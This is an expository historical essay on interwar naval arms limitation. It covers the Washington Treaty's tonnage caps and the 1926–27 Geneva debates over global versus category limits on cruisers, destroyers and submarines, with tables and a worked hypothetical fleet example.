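# Global versus category tonnage in interwar naval disarmament negotiations

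## Tonnage limits and what the Washington Treaty left open, 1922–1925

Between 1926 and 1936 the leading naval powers negotiated intermittently over limits on their fleets, and for much of that time they could not agree on what a limit should count. France and Italy favoured global tonnage, a single total for each navy that each country could divide among battleships, cruisers, submarines and other ships as it chose. ("Global" here means "total", as in French.) Britain favoured category limitation, a separate total for each type of ship. The dispute grew out of a treaty that five powers signed at Washington in February 1922, which capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but set no total for smaller warships.

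### Ships and tons

Battleships were the core of a fleet and carried the heaviest guns and thickest armour. Battlecruisers gave up some of that armour for speed. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, puts the average speed of a battleship in 1918 at about 21 knots and that of the more powerful battlecruisers at 31. Negotiators classed both as capital ships. The aircraft carrier was new, and in 1922 most navies still saw it as support for the big-gun ships.

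Cruisers scouted ahead of the fleet and screened its capital ships against torpedo attack. They also operated away from the fleet, often from overseas bases, to hunt or protect merchant shipping and enforce blockades. At the end of the First World War most cruisers weighed between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and carried guns of 6-inch calibre (the width of the bore), but Britain had already laid down the *Hawkins* class, of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns. A 6-inch shell weighed about 100 pounds and flew some ten miles, while an 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and flew more than fourteen, though the 6-inch gun fired much faster.

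Destroyers began as small craft for sinking torpedo boats. By 1918 a typical British or American destroyer weighed about 1,250 tons and guarded convoys as well as battle fleets. Submarines were smaller, usually 500 to 1,000 tons on the surface. They were poor at defending trade or stopping an invasion, but they were very good at sinking merchant ships and tied down enormous numbers of escorts. British delegates at Washington said that on average no more than nine or ten German submarines had operated near the British coasts at any one time. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines were together called auxiliary vessels, and nearly all of the later dispute concerned them.

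All these weights are displacements, meaning the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. American delegates at Washington preferred tonnage as the measure of naval strength because it was simple and because gun calibre, speed, armour and age usually correlated with it (Fanning 1994, *Peace and Disarmament*). But Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, would have preferred to set the battle-fleet ratios by number of ships.

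Navies weighed their ships in different conditions, so the treaty had to define a common one. Its "standard displacement" is the weight of a ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. The ton is the long ton of 2,240 pounds. However, ships already in service kept their national ratings, so the first fleet totals under the treaty included tonnages measured in different ways.

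A quantitative limit restricts the total tonnage or number of ships a navy may have. A qualitative limit restricts the size or guns of each ship, but not the number of ships. Under a quantitative limit of 150,000 tons of cruisers and a qualitative limit of 10,000 tons per cruiser, a navy can build fifteen cruisers of the largest size or thirty of 5,000 tons. Without the quantitative limit, it can build as many cruisers as it can pay for, as long as none exceeds 10,000 tons.

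### Three ways to count

Let xᵢ be a navy's tonnage in ships of type i. Three kinds of quantitative limit recur in the negotiations.

- **Global cap:** the sum of all the xᵢ is at most T. Only the total counts.
- **Category caps:** xᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every type i. Each type has its own ceiling, and tonnage that the owner leaves unused in one type is of no use in another.
- **Mixed cap:** each type has a figure cᵢ, the figures add up to T, and the owner may exceed cᵢ by a stated allowance aᵢ if it gives up as much elsewhere. So xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + aᵢ for every type, and the sum of all the xᵢ is still at most T.

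In *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, Braisted (1991) describes the global method as a "lump sum amount" within which a state could build "without regard to categories".

In a hypothetical example, a navy is allotted 300,000 tons, with 150,000 for cruisers, 100,000 for destroyers and 50,000 for submarines. Under a global cap, it may use all 300,000 tons for submarines. Under category caps, it may build only 50,000 tons of submarines, even if it builds no cruisers. Under a mixed cap that allows 20,000 tons to be transferred between categories, it may build up to 70,000 tons of submarines, provided that its cruisers and destroyers together total no more than 230,000 tons.

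A mixed cap limits each category but allows some tonnage to be transferred between categories. With no transfer allowance it is a set of category caps, and with a large enough allowance it is a global cap. For the same total, category caps are stricter, because any fleet that meets them also meets the global cap, while many fleets that meet the global cap exceed at least one category cap. Category caps give a navy less freedom in what it builds and let its rivals know more about what it can build. The arguments of 1926 began roughly with this trade-off.

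### What the treaty limited

The United States, Britain and Japan came out of the war with large battleship programmes that their treasuries and parliaments were reluctant to fund. President Harding called a conference, and Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened it on 12 November 1921 with a plan to stop building capital ships and scrap many of those afloat or under construction. The resulting tonnage totals appear in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the official British text.

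| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Writers often give the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The tonnages in fact work out at 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, and for carriers at about 5:5:3:2.2:2.2.

Both columns are category caps with no transfer between them, so a power that wanted fewer carriers could not use the spare tonnage for battleships. Each power could convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the converted ships had to fit within its existing carrier allowance.

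The treaty added qualitative limits of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns for a capital ship, and 27,000 tons for an ordinary carrier. It also imposed a ten-year building holiday on capital ships, with a few named exceptions. The treaty was to run at least until the end of 1936.

The treaty left France and Italy free to decide how to divide their replacement capital-ship tonnage among ships. The replacement tables for the United States, Britain and Japan list future capital ships one by one, at 35,000 tons each, with the years for laying them down. The French and Italian tables list tonnage instead, and in a note under each the government reserves the right to use its allotment as it thinks best, subject only to the total and the 35,000-ton limit on a single ship. France could thus build five ships of 35,000 tons or seven of 25,000. Both governments would later ask for global tonnage, which would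 extend this freedom from a single category to the whole navy.

For every other warship, the treaty set only a maximum size of 10,000 tons and a maximum gun calibre of 8 inches. Fanning traces these figures to a proposal that Hughes made in December 1921 on the advice of the US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers. The treaty did not limit the number of these ships or their total tonnage, and within a few years the leading navies were competing to build cruisers to exactly the permitted maximum.

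### Why the auxiliaries escaped

Hughes had meant to limit auxiliary vessels too. The last of the four principles in his opening speech, as repeated in a US State Department telegram, was that capital-ship tonnage should serve as the measure of navies, with "a proportionate allowance of auxiliary combatant craft". The American plan proposed 450,000 tons of auxiliary surface vessels and 90,000 tons of submarines each for Britain and the United States, with less for Japan on the 5:5:3 ratio.

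At a meeting of the British Empire delegation the next day, 13 November, Beatty accepted the battleship ratio but opposed extending it to auxiliaries. He argued that Britain's colonies and trade required a large number of these ships, regardless of how many another navy had. Hall identifies this as the first appearance in naval limitation of the doctrine of "absolute requirements", which shaped British policy for the next two decades.

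A battle fleet has to deter another battle fleet, so two powers can both feel reasonably safe at rough equality. But a power protecting its trade wants several times the attacker's strength, because a single raider can occupy many hunters. How many times depends on the length of its sea routes, the traffic on them, the use of convoys and the number of bases along the way. More than one power can make this argument, however, and two powers cannot each have several times the other's cruisers. A rival may also see a potential raider in a ship that its owner considers purely defensive. Planners between the wars kept trying to turn these factors into a formula, but Hall thinks no formula could give a definite answer.

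Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, then told the full conference that Britain accepted the Hughes plan "in spirit and in principle". The British and American governments later disagreed about how much he had accepted. American negotiators took the phrase to cover the 450,000 tons of auxiliaries, and so to promise equality in cruisers, while the British held that it did not. Hall's account supports the British on what they intended, since the delegation had adopted Beatty's position almost entirely. But Beatty had spoken in a private meeting, so an American who heard only the public statement had some reason to think that Britain had accepted the part about auxiliaries.

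The French objected more forcefully about a month later. On 15 December Admiral de Bon, the chief French naval adviser, claimed 350,000 tons of capital ships, twice what Hughes was offering. Hughes bypassed de Bon and appealed to Aristide Briand, the French prime minister, who accepted 175,000. Briand had to give the French navy something in return, so he instructed de Bon to join the British in refusing limits on auxiliaries. A cable of 20 December in the Press Association's *France Accepts Ratio* reported that France had accepted the ratio for capital ships but declined it for cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines, which the report called "defensive ships".

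The French cabinet would not accept less than 330,000 tons of auxiliaries and 90,000 tons of submarines. France's battleship quota was a third of Britain's. The same proportion of the American auxiliary figures would have given France 150,000 tons of surface vessels and 30,000 tons of submarines, so the cabinet was asking for more than twice that surface tonnage and three times that submarine tonnage. Its reasons were similar to Beatty's, long trade routes and a scattered empire, but France also did not want to concede equality to Italy in yet more kinds of ship.

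When their proposal to abolish submarines failed, the British announced that they could accept no limit on the cruisers and destroyers they needed to hunt them. Many people therefore blamed France for the lack of tonnage limits on all three types. The U.S. Naval Institute's 1927 article *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* calls this unfair because Italy and Japan also opposed abolition, and the United States at least partly did. Beatty had also rejected a ratio for auxiliaries before France refused one, which further weakens the case for blaming France alone.

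No one fought very hard to save the proposed limits on auxiliaries. These ships cost less than battleships and interested the public less. Most of the powers had more of them left over from the war than they could easily man, and nobody was yet racing to build them. Hall suggests that the delegates found it simplest to drop an issue that might have endangered the agreement on battleships.

When the powers deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, the French representative declared that the treaty's ratios did not reflect the relative importance of each country's maritime interests and could not be extended to other categories of ship.

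### From Rome to the Preparatory Commission

The League of Nations took up the question because its Covenant obliged its Council to draw up plans for reducing armaments, and because the Treaty of Versailles had disarmed Germany with the stated aim of making a general limitation possible. In February 1924 the League gathered naval representatives in Rome to see whether the Washington principles could apply to other navies. It invited the ten states on its Council and every other state that owned capital ships. The United States stayed away because it was wary of the League. Turkey, which was still technically at war, also stayed away.

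The meeting lasted ten days and ended without agreement. Delegates could not assess the naval balances in the Baltic, the Aegean, the Mediterranean and South American waters at a single conference. The smaller powers were as sensitive about formal inferiority as France had been, and would not cut their capital ships in proportion to the Washington reductions. According to Hall, the Soviet Union refused to consider limits until it had normal relations with its neighbours, and indicated that it would want 400,000 tons of capital ships, well above Japan's quota.

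The League then approached disarmament through security. The Geneva Protocol of October 1924 tied compulsory arbitration of disputes to a disarmament conference planned for June 1925. Stanley Baldwin's new government in Britain would not accept automatic worldwide commitments, and the Protocol never took effect. Britain instead negotiated the regional Locarno agreements on European security. Expecting these agreements, the League's Assembly asked in September 1925 for preparatory work on a disarmament conference, and on 12 December the Council set up the Preparatory Commission for the Disarmament Conference.

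Its membership was much wider than Washington's. It included the ten members of the Council, among them Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The League also invited the three great powers outside it (the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union) and six other European states, mostly neighbours of the Soviet Union. Viscount Cecil represented Britain, and Hugh Gibson, the ambassador to Belgium, represented the United States.

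Gibson's government was divided over whether to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to auxiliaries. Frank Kellogg, who had succeeded Hughes as secretary of state, wanted to do so, but the General Board had advised against it in 1925. The Board reasoned that Britain had far more naval bases and merchant ships, so equal limits on warships would only add to its advantage. Braisted recounts that the secretary of the navy sent the report back and told the Board to reconsider.

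The Commission's job was to draft a disarmament convention for land, sea and air, leaving only the numbers for governments to fill in at the later conference. At Washington, Hughes had proposed tonnages on the opening day, and the method had followed from them. The Commission instead had to settle what kind of total a navy would have before anyone said how large that total should be.

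## The arguments for one total and for separate limits, 1926

The Preparatory Commission opened in Geneva on 18 May 1926, three months late because the French had asked for more time. Gibson reported in a telegram to Kellogg that Joseph Paul-Boncour, the chief French delegate, had withdrawn his candidacy for president at the last moment and nominated the Dutch delegate, Loudon. The delegates then needed a committee of experts. The League already had a standing one, but the Americans refused to sit on a League body, so Cecil proposed a new committee, which became Sub-Commission A, with an army, a navy and an air expert from each country. Fanning notes that its membership was essentially the same as that of the League's committee, except for the added Americans. A second committee took the economic questions.

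Cecil and Paul-Boncour opened with positions they hardly changed over the next year. Cecil thought the powers might reach further agreements on cruisers and submarines. He was willing to reduce the size of British cruisers, but warned that their number was "largely a question of overseas commitments". Paul-Boncour wanted a single convention for land, sea and air, with international supervision and a limit on each navy's total tonnage. On 26 May the Commission adjourned and left the dispute to the experts.

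### The vote in Sub-Commission A

The experts first argued about whether the inquiry should cover navies, since Kellogg would have preferred a separate naval conference. The Evening Star's *Disarmament* (1926) reported that in mid-June they recommended including naval armaments, against British and American opinion. A few weeks later, the Otago Daily Times' *Armaments Question* (1926) reported that the League's commission had reaffirmed the French view that military, naval and air armaments were interchangeable.

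By early July the discussion had narrowed to how to compare navies. This was a separate question from how to limit them, since a conference could compare two fleets by total tonnage and still cap each type of ship separately. But governments would argue about their relative strength in whatever unit the experts gave them, so that unit was likely to shape the limits too.

The French and Italian experts persuaded a majority to compare navies by total tonnage rather than by class. Walter Roberts, a British delegate, described the discussions as "tortuous and at times heated". Britain, the United States, Chile and Argentina filed a minority report against the decision.

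The *Journal de Genève*, a Swiss newspaper, complained that Czechoslovakia, which had no navy, and Poland, which had almost none, were trying to impose decisions on the British Empire and the United States. The complaint was fair about the voting, since a landlocked state's vote counted as much as Britain's. But France and Italy, two of the five Washington powers, sided with Poland and Czechoslovakia, and a general convention would bind small navies as well as large ones. Poland and Czechoslovakia were also French allies, which may explain their votes better than their views on warships do.

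The vote was not binding. Two ministers answered questions about it in the British Parliament on 14 July (Hansard, 1926). William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the navy, agreed that the decision conflicted with the Washington principles, but said that it dealt only with methods of comparison and did not affect the British building programme. Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, explained that minority reports would go to the full Commission and that a dissenting country could still keep its freedom of action at the eventual conference.

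Japan was not among the countries that filed the minority report, which leaves its position in July 1926 uncertain. In January the Otago Daily Times' *Disarmament Commission* (1926) had grouped it with France and Italy as a power that regarded the armaments problem as indivisible, but a government could hold that view of the convention's scope and still want separate limits for each type of ship. In April 1927 the Japanese delegate, Sato, sided with Britain in supporting limitation by categories but opposed fixing the size of ships within them, as the Manawatu Times' *Britain Proposes Numerical Limit* (1927) reported.

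Sub-Commission A resumed on 2 August and had made little progress by early September. Admiral Hilary Jones, the chief American naval expert, agreed with a Swedish colleague that they were technical experts working under purely political instructions. Gibson complained in a telegram on the eve of the Commission's second session, which opened on 22 September, that Paul-Boncour was filling the press with claims that other countries were obstructing the work. In late October, the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) carried news from Paris that the Sub-Commission's report was finished. It also said that the report endorsed another French view contested by Britain and America, that any assessment of a country's armaments had to take account of its manpower and industry.

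### The French case

France's main argument was that a weaker navy has to choose its own mix of ships. The Washington Treaty allowed France a third of Britain's battleship tonnage, so it could not expect to win a fleet action, even with one more battleship. Another submarine might be more useful, because it could threaten a battleship that France could not match and force an enemy to guard its merchant ships. *World Sea Power* (Taranaki Daily News, 1927) reported that Paul-Boncour told the Commission on 6 April 1927 that France wanted to allocate tonnage among the smaller classes according to its special needs. Fanning writes that a single total would let the French go on building submarines, their most effective vessel.

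France also had limited money, so a rule that reserved part of its fleet for ships it did not want would have wasted some of its tonnage allowance. With 45,000 tons to spare, France could add either one large battleship, with 10,000 tons left over, or thirty ocean-going submarines. Nobody in London thought these were equivalent, and the French argument for a single total rested largely on that difference.

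*Disarmament* (1927), an assessment of the negotiations in the British weekly *The Spectator*, described France as having no need of large, long-range ships and wanting only a flotilla to protect its shores. Submarines and destroyers could not carry a war into distant waters, so France could even present its preference for them as proof of peaceful intentions. *The Spectator* considered this argument sincere, but answered that the policy meant no disarmament and possibly an increase in tonnage.

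The coastal version of the argument also fits badly with the French cabinet's 1921 case for auxiliaries, which rested partly on France's long trade routes and scattered empire. A submarine that can protect distant routes can also attack them. France could reasonably say that it had both a coast and an empire to defend, but it could not then offer the short range of its ships as a reassurance.

Paul-Boncour also appealed to France's earlier concessions. According to the Auckland Star's *Geneva Discussions* (1927), he said on 12 April that his country had accepted a great disproportion at Washington and so could not accept restraints on how it used its tonnage in the remaining classes. This appeal to fairness had some force, because France had agreed to a low battleship figure on the understanding that the ratio would not extend to other ships. But that understanding did not entitle France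 to an undivided total. A treaty could set separate, generous ceilings for French cruisers and submarines, on a different ratio from battleships.

France also argued that land, sea and air forces were interdependent. In the April debate Paul-Boncour said that if a convention ignored even one category of force, states could deceive each other by disguising what their forces were for. He recalled that sailors had fought in the war as landing parties as well as ships' crews. The argument reflected French worry about Germany, which had more people and industry than France. France was reluctant to settle naval limits while the balance on land was unsettled.

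Paul-Boncour was answering Cecil, who had opened the debate. Cecil had argued that taking on more men than it needed would not make a navy more formidable, and that limiting ships would also limit their crews. The American and Japanese delegates supported Cecil, while the Germans and Swedes supported Paul-Boncour. The Spectator compared a single scheme for all three services to one set of rules for cricket, football and golf.

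Paul-Boncour's claim that the services depend on each other, even if true, does not imply that a navy should have a single total. A convention can cover all three services and still list cruisers and submarines separately. His warning about disguised forces is, if anything, a reason for more detailed categories. And if all armaments are interchangeable, there seems to be no reason to let a state exchange battleships for submarines but not for tanks.

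The last French argument was that a convention would run for years, and a government that had agreed to tonnage limits for each category could not easily adjust when a new weapon appeared or a neighbour changed its plans. A single total would let it change its building programme. The British made a similar argument when it suited them, opposing limits on military budgets because these might hinder technological change. But their main objection to a single total was that it would leave other countries uncertain about what a government would build.

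### Italy's reasons

Italy had obtained the same allowances as France at Washington and wanted that parity to extend to the whole fleet. Equal limits on total tonnage would have given Italy formal equality without requiring it to match France in cruisers, destroyers and submarines separately, and Italy could have spent its limited money on the ships most useful in the Mediterranean. Negotiating by category would also have given France several chances to argue for more tonnage, such as extra cruisers for its colonies.

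Italy's reaction to the French draft convention of 1927 fits this reading. The draft distinguished between ships for home defence and ships for the colonies. General De Marinis, the Italian delegate, called it unacceptable because Italy could not discuss dividing its fleet that way. Paul-Boncour then dropped the distinction, according to the Press Association's report *The Geneva Conference* (1927). France had the larger empire, so a separate colonial allowance would have been an obvious way to give it an advantage.

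Equal ceilings in every category, however, would have produced parity just as well as equal totals. France and Italy agreed on setting one total per navy but not on what the two totals should be. France had Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts as well as an empire to defend, so an Italian fleet of equal size concentrated in the Mediterranean would have been superior there.

### The British case

The British first argued that listing tonnage by type shows more about whether two navies are equal than a single total does. A 35,000-ton battleship weighs as much as twenty-eight destroyers of 1,250 tons, but one cannot do the work of the other. The Americans had held at Washington that tonnage usually goes along with fighting power, which is a fair assumption when comparing two battleships but a poor one when comparing a battleship with a flotilla of submarines.

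A French expert could answer that comparing fleets category by category is also misleading, because submarines seldom fight submarines and France wanted them to counter battleships, in which it was inferior. A table showing France behind in battleships and ahead in submarines would be accurate, but no one could tell from it which country was safer. The British argument is a good reason not to rely on total tonnage alone, but a weaker reason to set a separate limit for each category.

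Cecil argued for separate limits on the ground that they would prevent surprise. In the April 1927 debate he said that an agreement should forestall competition, give every nation full knowledge of its neighbours' strength and eliminate "the surprise element". Without that knowledge, governments would build against what their rivals might have, and their rivals would do the same. Britain would starve if its seaborne trade stopped, so it could not wait to find out what a rival had built with tonnage not assigned to any category. He concluded that the only effective measure was to fix the number of ships in each category.

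Some of this could be achieved without category limits. The Swedish delegate suggested that every navy should have a total, that only the great powers should also have category limits, and that everyone should publish building programmes in advance. The French later offered to state their plans by category and to give the League a year's notice of any change, as Cecil recounted in *Headway*, the monthly of the League of Nations Union (1927). By making the offer, they conceded that surprise was a real problem. But publication weakens the argument from surprise more than the argument from competition, because a rival would know what was coming but the amount would not be limited. A year was also little time to finance and build large ships in response.

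Britain also objected that the French proposals would leave wide scope for competition in the size and gun-power of ships. This was a weaker objection, at least to total tonnage as such, because a treaty can limit the size and guns of each ship without dividing the total. The Washington Treaty already contained such limits. A navy with a category cap also has a reason to build each ship as powerful as the rules permit, particularly if the cap counts ships rather than tons. Cecil understood this and wanted limits on number, size and gun calibre together.

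The best British argument concerned submarines. According to Hall, the Royal Navy's battle fleets were useless against U-boats during the war, and the Allies countered them only with a massive number of destroyers and escorts, which only the United States could supply. The number of escorts Britain needed therefore depended on a rival's decision to build submarines. If the rival were free to build them at any time, Britain could not settle on a figure for its own destroyers.

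This argument was awkward for Britain in another way. If the number of British escorts depended on French submarines, then Britain's needs were relative to other navies. Cecil had allowed for "dependence on the size of other navies" in his opening speech, but thought it hardly applied to cruisers. He may have been right about cruisers on distant patrol, but at Washington the British had refused limits on cruisers as well as destroyers because they needed both to hunt submarines.

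Britain was also reluctant to say what its absolute requirements depended on. In 1928 the French proposed basing cruiser strength on the length of each country's sea communications. Cushendun (1928), a cabinet minister, telegraphed the foreign secretary that the Admiralty objected to this as an unsound basis. Other governments could hardly check a country's claim of need if that country would not accept the most obvious measure of it.

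### Why the United States and Japan preferred categories

The Americans wanted to keep what they had won at the Washington Conference, and Kellogg instructed his delegates to uphold its ratios. Jones found the French and Italians so hostile to everything done at Washington that he saw little chance of agreement. According to the United Press Association's *Naval Tonnage* (1929), Gibson later told the Commission that category limits were the simplest and fairest method and had been proved at Washington.

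However, the Washington Conference had proved this only for battleships and carriers. It had failed to agree on auxiliaries, the ships now under discussion.

The United States also favored separate limits because it wanted equality with Britain. In September 1926 Gibson told Cecil informally that his country wanted a navy "second to none", so that no one could again interfere with neutral shipping as Britain had done when it blockaded Germany. Equal limits in each category would give the United States parity in cruisers, the ships that enforced blockades. Under an equal total alone, Britain might have put more of its tonnage into cruisers and left the United States with a weaker cruiser force.

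The Americans did not often argue the point. In the spring of 1927 Gibson reported that his delegation thought it best to let others state American views where they were willing to, and to stay out of controversial debates.

The newspaper reports of Sato's speech record his preference for category limits but not his reason for it. A likely reason is that Japan measured itself mainly against the American fleet, which was larger and better funded. Under a free total, the United States could have concentrated on whichever type of ship threatened Japan most, while under category ceilings Tokyo would at least know the maximum for each type. Sato's objection to fixed ship sizes makes sense from the same position, since a navy with less tonnage than its rivals will want each ship to be as good as possible. Japan therefore supported only part of the British scheme, since Cecil wanted to control individual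 ships as well as categories.

### Thirty submarines

An invented example shows what the British feared. Countries A and B have identical fleets of 400,000 tons each. A feeds itself, while B imports its food by sea. A then cuts its battleship tonnage by 45,000 tons and uses it to build thirty more submarines of 1,500 tons each.

B's merchant ships now face fifty submarines instead of twenty. If B needs two more 1,250-ton escorts for each new submarine, it must build sixty ships totaling 75,000 tons. B is already at its ceiling, so it too gives up battleships to make room.

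| Type | Both navies at the start (tons) | A after its change (tons) | B after its reply (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 200,000 | 155,000 | 125,000 |
| Cruisers | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Destroyers | 70,000 | 70,000 | 145,000 |
| Submarines | 30,000 | 75,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

A has cut its battle fleet and yet finishes 30,000 tons ahead in battleships. Neither navy has broken the limit.

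The result depends on how many escorts each submarine requires. If each new submarine displaces s tons and requires r escorts of e tons each, B must move more tonnage than A whenever r × e is greater than s. For these ships, the threshold is 1.2 escorts per submarine. At one escort per submarine, B would need only 37,500 tons and would end up ahead in battleships. Experience in the war suggests a ratio well above 1.2.

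B could instead organise its merchant ships into convoys and manage with fewer escorts, or accept more losses. It could also build thirty submarines, but these would not protect its food supply, and A has little trade for them to attack. B also has to start late, because under a free total it may not learn of A's plan until the submarines are under construction.

If a treaty turns the starting fleets into category caps, A may leave 45,000 tons of battleships unbuilt, but it still cannot have more than 30,000 tons of submarines, or twenty boats. B can then plan its escorts against twenty submarines for as long as the treaty lasts.

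The caps restrict B as well. Its 70,000 tons of destroyers allow fifty-six ships, and if B needs more than that to counter twenty submarines, it cannot build them. B's safety depends as much on the size of the submarine cap as on the use of separate caps. In 1921 the French cabinet had asked for 90,000 tons of submarines, enough for sixty boats of this size. A cap that high would allow A more submarines than it builds under the single total in the example.

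### Who stood to gain

The Spectator thought that a limit on total tonnage would probably leave Britain without enough ships to police its empire, while France would have a much larger navy of small craft than before. The prediction about France is plausible, but a single total could not by itself leave Britain short of ships, because it is a looser rule than separate limits. Britain's objection was to the freedom that the rule gave other countries. Britain would be short of ships if the total was too low, or if French submarine building forced it to move tonnage into escorts.

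A limit on total tonnage therefore favoured navies that wanted to specialise, especially those with cheap ways of threatening a stronger opponent. Category limits favoured navies that wanted ships of every type and could afford them, chiefly those of Britain and the United States in 1926. They also favoured any power whose trade made it vulnerable to a sudden change in a rival's fleet. Each side recommended as a general principle the method that suited its own navy, which is a reason to examine the arguments closely but does not refute them.

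Britain's position on cruisers was the hardest to reconcile with its principle of separate limits. In May 1926 Cecil suggested that the discussion might cover only the size of cruisers and not their number. But if one category has no limit, neither does the fleet as a whole. France could fairly object that Britain wanted to limit the number of ships France needed most while remaining free to build as many as it wanted of the ships Britain needed most.

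The British had a practical reason for their preference. According to Bridgeman's figures, reported in *Headway*, a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns cost £2,140,000 to build, and a 6,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns cost £1,150,000. With 60,000 tons, Britain could build six large cruisers for about £12.8 million or ten small ones for £11.5 million. The ten would cost more to maintain, at £1.5 million a year against £1.29 million, but they could patrol more places at once. But any rival's large cruiser would outgun them, so Britain needed other navies to accept the smaller size too.

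A British delegate could defend this as consistent, because categories let each navy argue for its needs type by type. Britain could ask for many small cruisers without claiming as many submarines as anyone else. That defence works only if Britain accepts some limit in the end, however high. By April 1927 Cecil was saying that every category should have a fixed number, and at Geneva that summer Britain put its cruiser requirement at seventy. But the defence does not cover Britain's 1928 agreement with France, which set no ceiling on light cruisers.

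When Gibson raised cruisers in September 1926, Cecil told him that the Admiralty did not object to equality, because Britain cared about its absolute number of cruisers rather than its number relative to America's. Jones then went to London to ask Beatty directly whether Britain accepted equality in all categories, and Beatty agreed "unequivocally". Fanning questions how seriously Beatty meant this, since many of his colleagues did not accept equality and he had recently opposed it himself. Beatty may have conceded the one issue he knew Jones cared about while sounding him out on others.

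## The British and French draft conventions of 1927

The Preparatory Commission opened its third session in Geneva on 21 March 1927. Cecil tabled a complete draft disarmament convention that day, and the Foreign Office released the text in Britain the same day. *Headway* reported that some people had expected this, though apparently not the French. Paul-Boncour presented a French draft two days later.

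### Nine limits or one

The British draft divided warships into nine classes, each with its own limit, while the French draft gave each navy a single total tonnage. According to AP's *Naval Arms Cut Based on Total Tonnage* (1927), each power would make up its total with whatever vessels best suited its interests and defence. The French government had proposed much the same thing in a note to Washington on 15 February, which Herrick (1927), the American ambassador in Paris, telegraphed home in translation. France wanted each power to receive "a global tonnage that it remains free to divide".

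Neither side proposed figures. For the five Washington powers, the nine classes in the British draft would have required forty-five limits, some of which the 1922 treaty had already settled, while the French method required only five. The French draft was therefore simpler to negotiate, but under it each government would have known much less about what the others could build.

Cecil wanted to limit the number of ships as well as their tonnage. According to the Manawatu Times, he argued on 6 April that limiting numbers was more important because they were the essential element in a fleet's strength. A limit on numbers was also easier to verify, though he does not seem to have mentioned this. A foreign naval attaché could count the cruisers in a harbour but had to rely largely on the owning government's figures for their tonnage.

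The two drafts also differed on how to monitor compliance with their limits. The first provision of the British draft required each party to report to the League's secretary-general every year, according to the Australian and New Zealand Cable Association's *League of Nations* (1927). The French draft provided for supervision on the signatories' territory. Paul-Boncour, whom Gibson found conciliatory, said he would have preferred to use existing League bodies and had proposed a new Permanent Disarmament Commission only to accommodate the United States, which was not a League member.

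The Spectator defended the British approach, arguing that the Washington method of trusting a nation's conscience had worked very well and that too much investigation tended to provoke evasion. But the Washington Treaty set totals only for capital ships and carriers, which are large, few and hard to hide, so its record was weaker evidence that trust would work for submarines and destroyers.

### The bargaining of April

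The naval debate began on 6 April with the French draft's proposal to limit naval personnel as well as armies. Cecil opposed this, then surprised the Commission by saying that he could not discuss it further because he had telegraphed London for new instructions. Paul-Boncour remarked rather sarcastically that this was the second time Cecil's need for instructions had held up the discussion.

The delegates meanwhile turned to ships. Sato, the Japanese delegate, supported Cecil on limiting tonnage by category but did not support him on fixing the size of ships, so even the governments that favoured categories had not agreed on a text.

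The Swedish delegate then proposed total tonnage limits for every navy, category limits for the great powers alone, and advance publication of building programmes. This was sensible for small navies, because a state with a few coastal vessels was unlikely to start an arms race by replacing a gunboat with a submarine, and nine separate quotas would have been a nuisance to it. But France and Italy, the chief supporters of a single total, were great powers, and the scheme would have bound them by category much as the British draft did. It nevertheless seemed to encourage compromise, and the Commission adjourned after Paul-Boncour promised a new proposal.

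His compromise kept the Swedish ideas of a total and advance publication but made the category limits much weaker. Each power would accept a total tonnage and state how it planned to divide it among four groups: capital ships, aircraft carriers, surface ships of up to 10,000 tons, and submarines. It could later change the division as long as it stayed within the total and gave the League notice, which Cecil put at a year in his account for the League of Nations Union.

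The compromise made only the total binding. The other four figures were statements of intent that each government could revise. Treated as a mixed cap, the compromise allowed each group to receive transfers up to the full tonnage of the rest of the navy. The Washington powers, however, were still bound by the 1922 ceilings on capital ships and carriers, so they could transfer tonnage out of those two groups but could not use the compromise to exceed the ceilings. Among auxiliaries, the compromise separated only surface ships from submarines, and each government could change the division of tonnage between them with a year's notice.

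The country with the hypothetical navy of 150,000 tons of cruisers, 100,000 of destroyers and 50,000 of submarines might want to use all its destroyer tonnage for something else.

| Change | British draft | French draft | Swedish suggestion | French compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tons from destroyers to cruisers | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed for a great power | Allowed without notice |
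| 100,000 tons from destroyers to submarines | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed for a great power | Allowed after a year's notice |

Britain objected mainly to the freedom in the first row. Because cruisers and destroyers both belonged to the group of surface ships up to 10,000 tons, the owner could give up every destroyer and have twenty-five cruisers of the largest size instead of fifteen, without changing the figures it had sent to the League. Britain worried about meeting such ships on its trade routes, and the compromise would not even have given it advance warning of them.

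The compromise dealt better with submarines. Britain would have had a year's warning before a rival moved tonnage into them. The broad group that Britain disliked would also have helped it, because the group included both cruisers and escorts. Britain could have started at once to use some of its cruiser tonnage for escorts, without giving notice. But the rival's submarine building would still have been limited only by the total tonnage for its whole navy.

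On 12 April Britain refused. The Auckland Star reported that it felt obliged to keep to categories and thought it vital not to interfere with the Washington settlement, which was working smoothly. Cecil added that Britain had special responsibilities at sea and would fail in them if it accepted a system that gave no real security.

The appeal to the Washington settlement was not very convincing, because the compromise would not have raised any Washington ceiling and the treaty had set no totals for the ships most in dispute. The British may have been concerned that if the powers got used to revising how they divided tonnage among smaller ships, some might ask for the same freedom with battleships when the Washington Treaty came up for renewal.

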